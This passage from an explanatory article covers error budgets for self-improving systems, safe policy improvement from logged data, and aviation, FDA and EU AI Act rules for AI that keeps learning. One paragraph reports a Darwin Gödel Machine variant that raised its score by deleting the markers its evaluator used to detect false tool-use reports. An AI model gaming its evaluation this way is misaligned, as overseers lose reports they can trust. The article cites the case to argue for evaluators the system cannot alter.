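paired samples. For a gain of 0.02 and a 90% chance of detecting it, this comes to about 59,000 for the first test and 126,000 for the hundredth. The hundredth test has a far stricter error limit but needs only about twice as many samples, because the limit enters through a logarithm. Halving the gain to 0.01 would quadruple both numbers.

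The formula gives a sufficient number of samples, not the smallest possible one. If the two versions differ in correctness on only a tenth of the samples, a sharper test could detect the same gain with roughly 2,600 samples for the first test and 8,000 for the hundredth.

Wu and colleagues tested their method on a program that calculates the areas under 36 curves and can change how finely it divides each one. They simulated 2,000 trajectories with 40 proposed changes each. They compared the method with one alternative that adopted every change that passed screening and another that used a 5% error limit for each confirmation test but had no overall budget.

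| Rule for adopting a change | Trajectories with a non-improving change | Average final score | Comparisons per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 5% limit for each test | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Overall error budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

The second test on fresh data clearly prevented mistakes. The budget added nothing in this experiment, because the 5% limit for each test did just as well with a smaller downside. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate areas, even screening alone led to no mistakes.

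The budget mattered in simulations where many proposals had no effect, reducing the share of trajectories with a non-improving change from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were harmless, though, and it also rejected useful changes. When the largest available improvements were small, the system adopted 0.3 improvements per trajectory with the budget and 1.3 without it.

A strict budget can eventually stop a system from learning. Suppose each test compares two versions on 20 tasks, and each comparison has a winner. If the versions are equally good, the new one wins all 20 with a probability of about one in a million. With δ = 0.05, the limit falls below this probability at the 229th test, and from then on even 20 wins out of 20 are not enough for the system to adopt the new version. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if the evidence available to each test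 is limited in a certain way, the system will adopt only finitely many changes. To keep learning, it has to collect more evidence for later tests.

### What the budget leaves fixed

The theorem covers one measure of success over one range of conditions. If the roads change, or the engineers decide to reward comfort as well as speed, the earlier comparisons no longer show that the current version is the best so far. The guarantee also applies only to average performance, so a new version could pass the test and still violate a specification that the old version met.

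The system must also be unable to alter the program that tests it, the test data or the record of how much of the budget it has spent. When Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce its agent's false reports of using software tools, one version scored well by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect such reports. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the evaluator outside the part of the system that can change, and any change to the evaluator needs a separate justification. Their system can improve almost everything except the standard by which its improvement is measured, whereas Schmidhuber's machine could in theory rewrite even the program that searches for proofs.

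### Judging a new controller from old data

These tests assume that engineers can safely try out the new version. For a car or a medical treatment, trying it may be the dangerous part. Safe policy improvement therefore estimates how well a new controller would do from data recorded with the old one. Philip Thomas and colleagues developed a well-known version in 2015, which Wu and colleagues count among the foundations of their method. It works as follows:

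1. Record many runs of the current controller, including the probability with which it chose each action.
2. Use some of the runs to find a promising new controller.
3. Use the remaining runs to calculate a lower bound on the new controller's average reward.
4. Adopt the new controller if this bound is above the required level, such as the old controller's average. Otherwise, keep the old one.

The third step reweights the recorded runs, as engineers reweight tests when the share of wet roads changes. Suppose the old controller chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new one would choose action 1 with probability 0.6. Each step in which the old controller took action 1 multiplies the run's weight by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and every other step multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Runs that are more likely under the new controller than under the old one therefore count for more.

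The weights become more uneven as runs get longer, so a few runs dominate the estimate. In this example, 1,000 recorded runs of 50 steps are about as informative as 140 runs of the new controller. With 500 steps, about 330 million recorded runs are as informative as one run of the new controller. As with any reweighting, the old data must also include the relevant cases, which here are the actions the new controller would take.

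Engineers can reduce the data needed by keeping the new controller close to the old one. Romain Laroche and colleagues proposed a method in 2019 that changes the controller's behaviour only where there are enough data and copies the old controller elsewhere. Another approach limits how much the probability of any action can increase. Anisimov and colleagues note that the guarantee of one such method, SPoRt, becomes uninformative for long runs. For example, if no action becomes more than 1.1 times as likely, then no run of 50 steps becomes more than 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely, and a 0.1% risk of a violation could rise to 11.7%. After 100 steps the factor is almost 14,000, so the limit on the risk exceeds 100%.

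### What regulators allow

Aviation regulators have mostly dealt with systems that stop learning before they enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed during use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and treats their safety separately. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance from the same year focuses on models that engineers train and freeze before approval. Engineers can retrain such a model between releases, but they must then justify the new version.

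Medical regulators allow more change after approval. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers include a "predetermined change control plan" when they apply to sell a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and its possible risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present their certified boxes as a possible way to meet such requirements. However, the manufacturer can also agree on tests beforehand and run them on each new version, because the FDA does not ask for a proof that covers every update in advance.

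A series of updates can all pass those tests while accuracy declines, if each update is compared only with the version before it. For example, if each may be up to one percentage point less accurate than the previous version, ten updates could reduce a device's accuracy from 95% to 85%. In 2021, Jean Feng and colleagues studied this gradual decline, which they call "bio-creep". Comparing every new version with the original as well would stop it.

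The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Such a system normally needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documents for the first assessment. The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that a system will learn from its own biased outputs. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

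A provider cannot list every change a continually learning system will make. To use the exemption, the provider would have to describe the permitted changes another way, such as by giving a range for each parameter or a minimum score on a fixed test.
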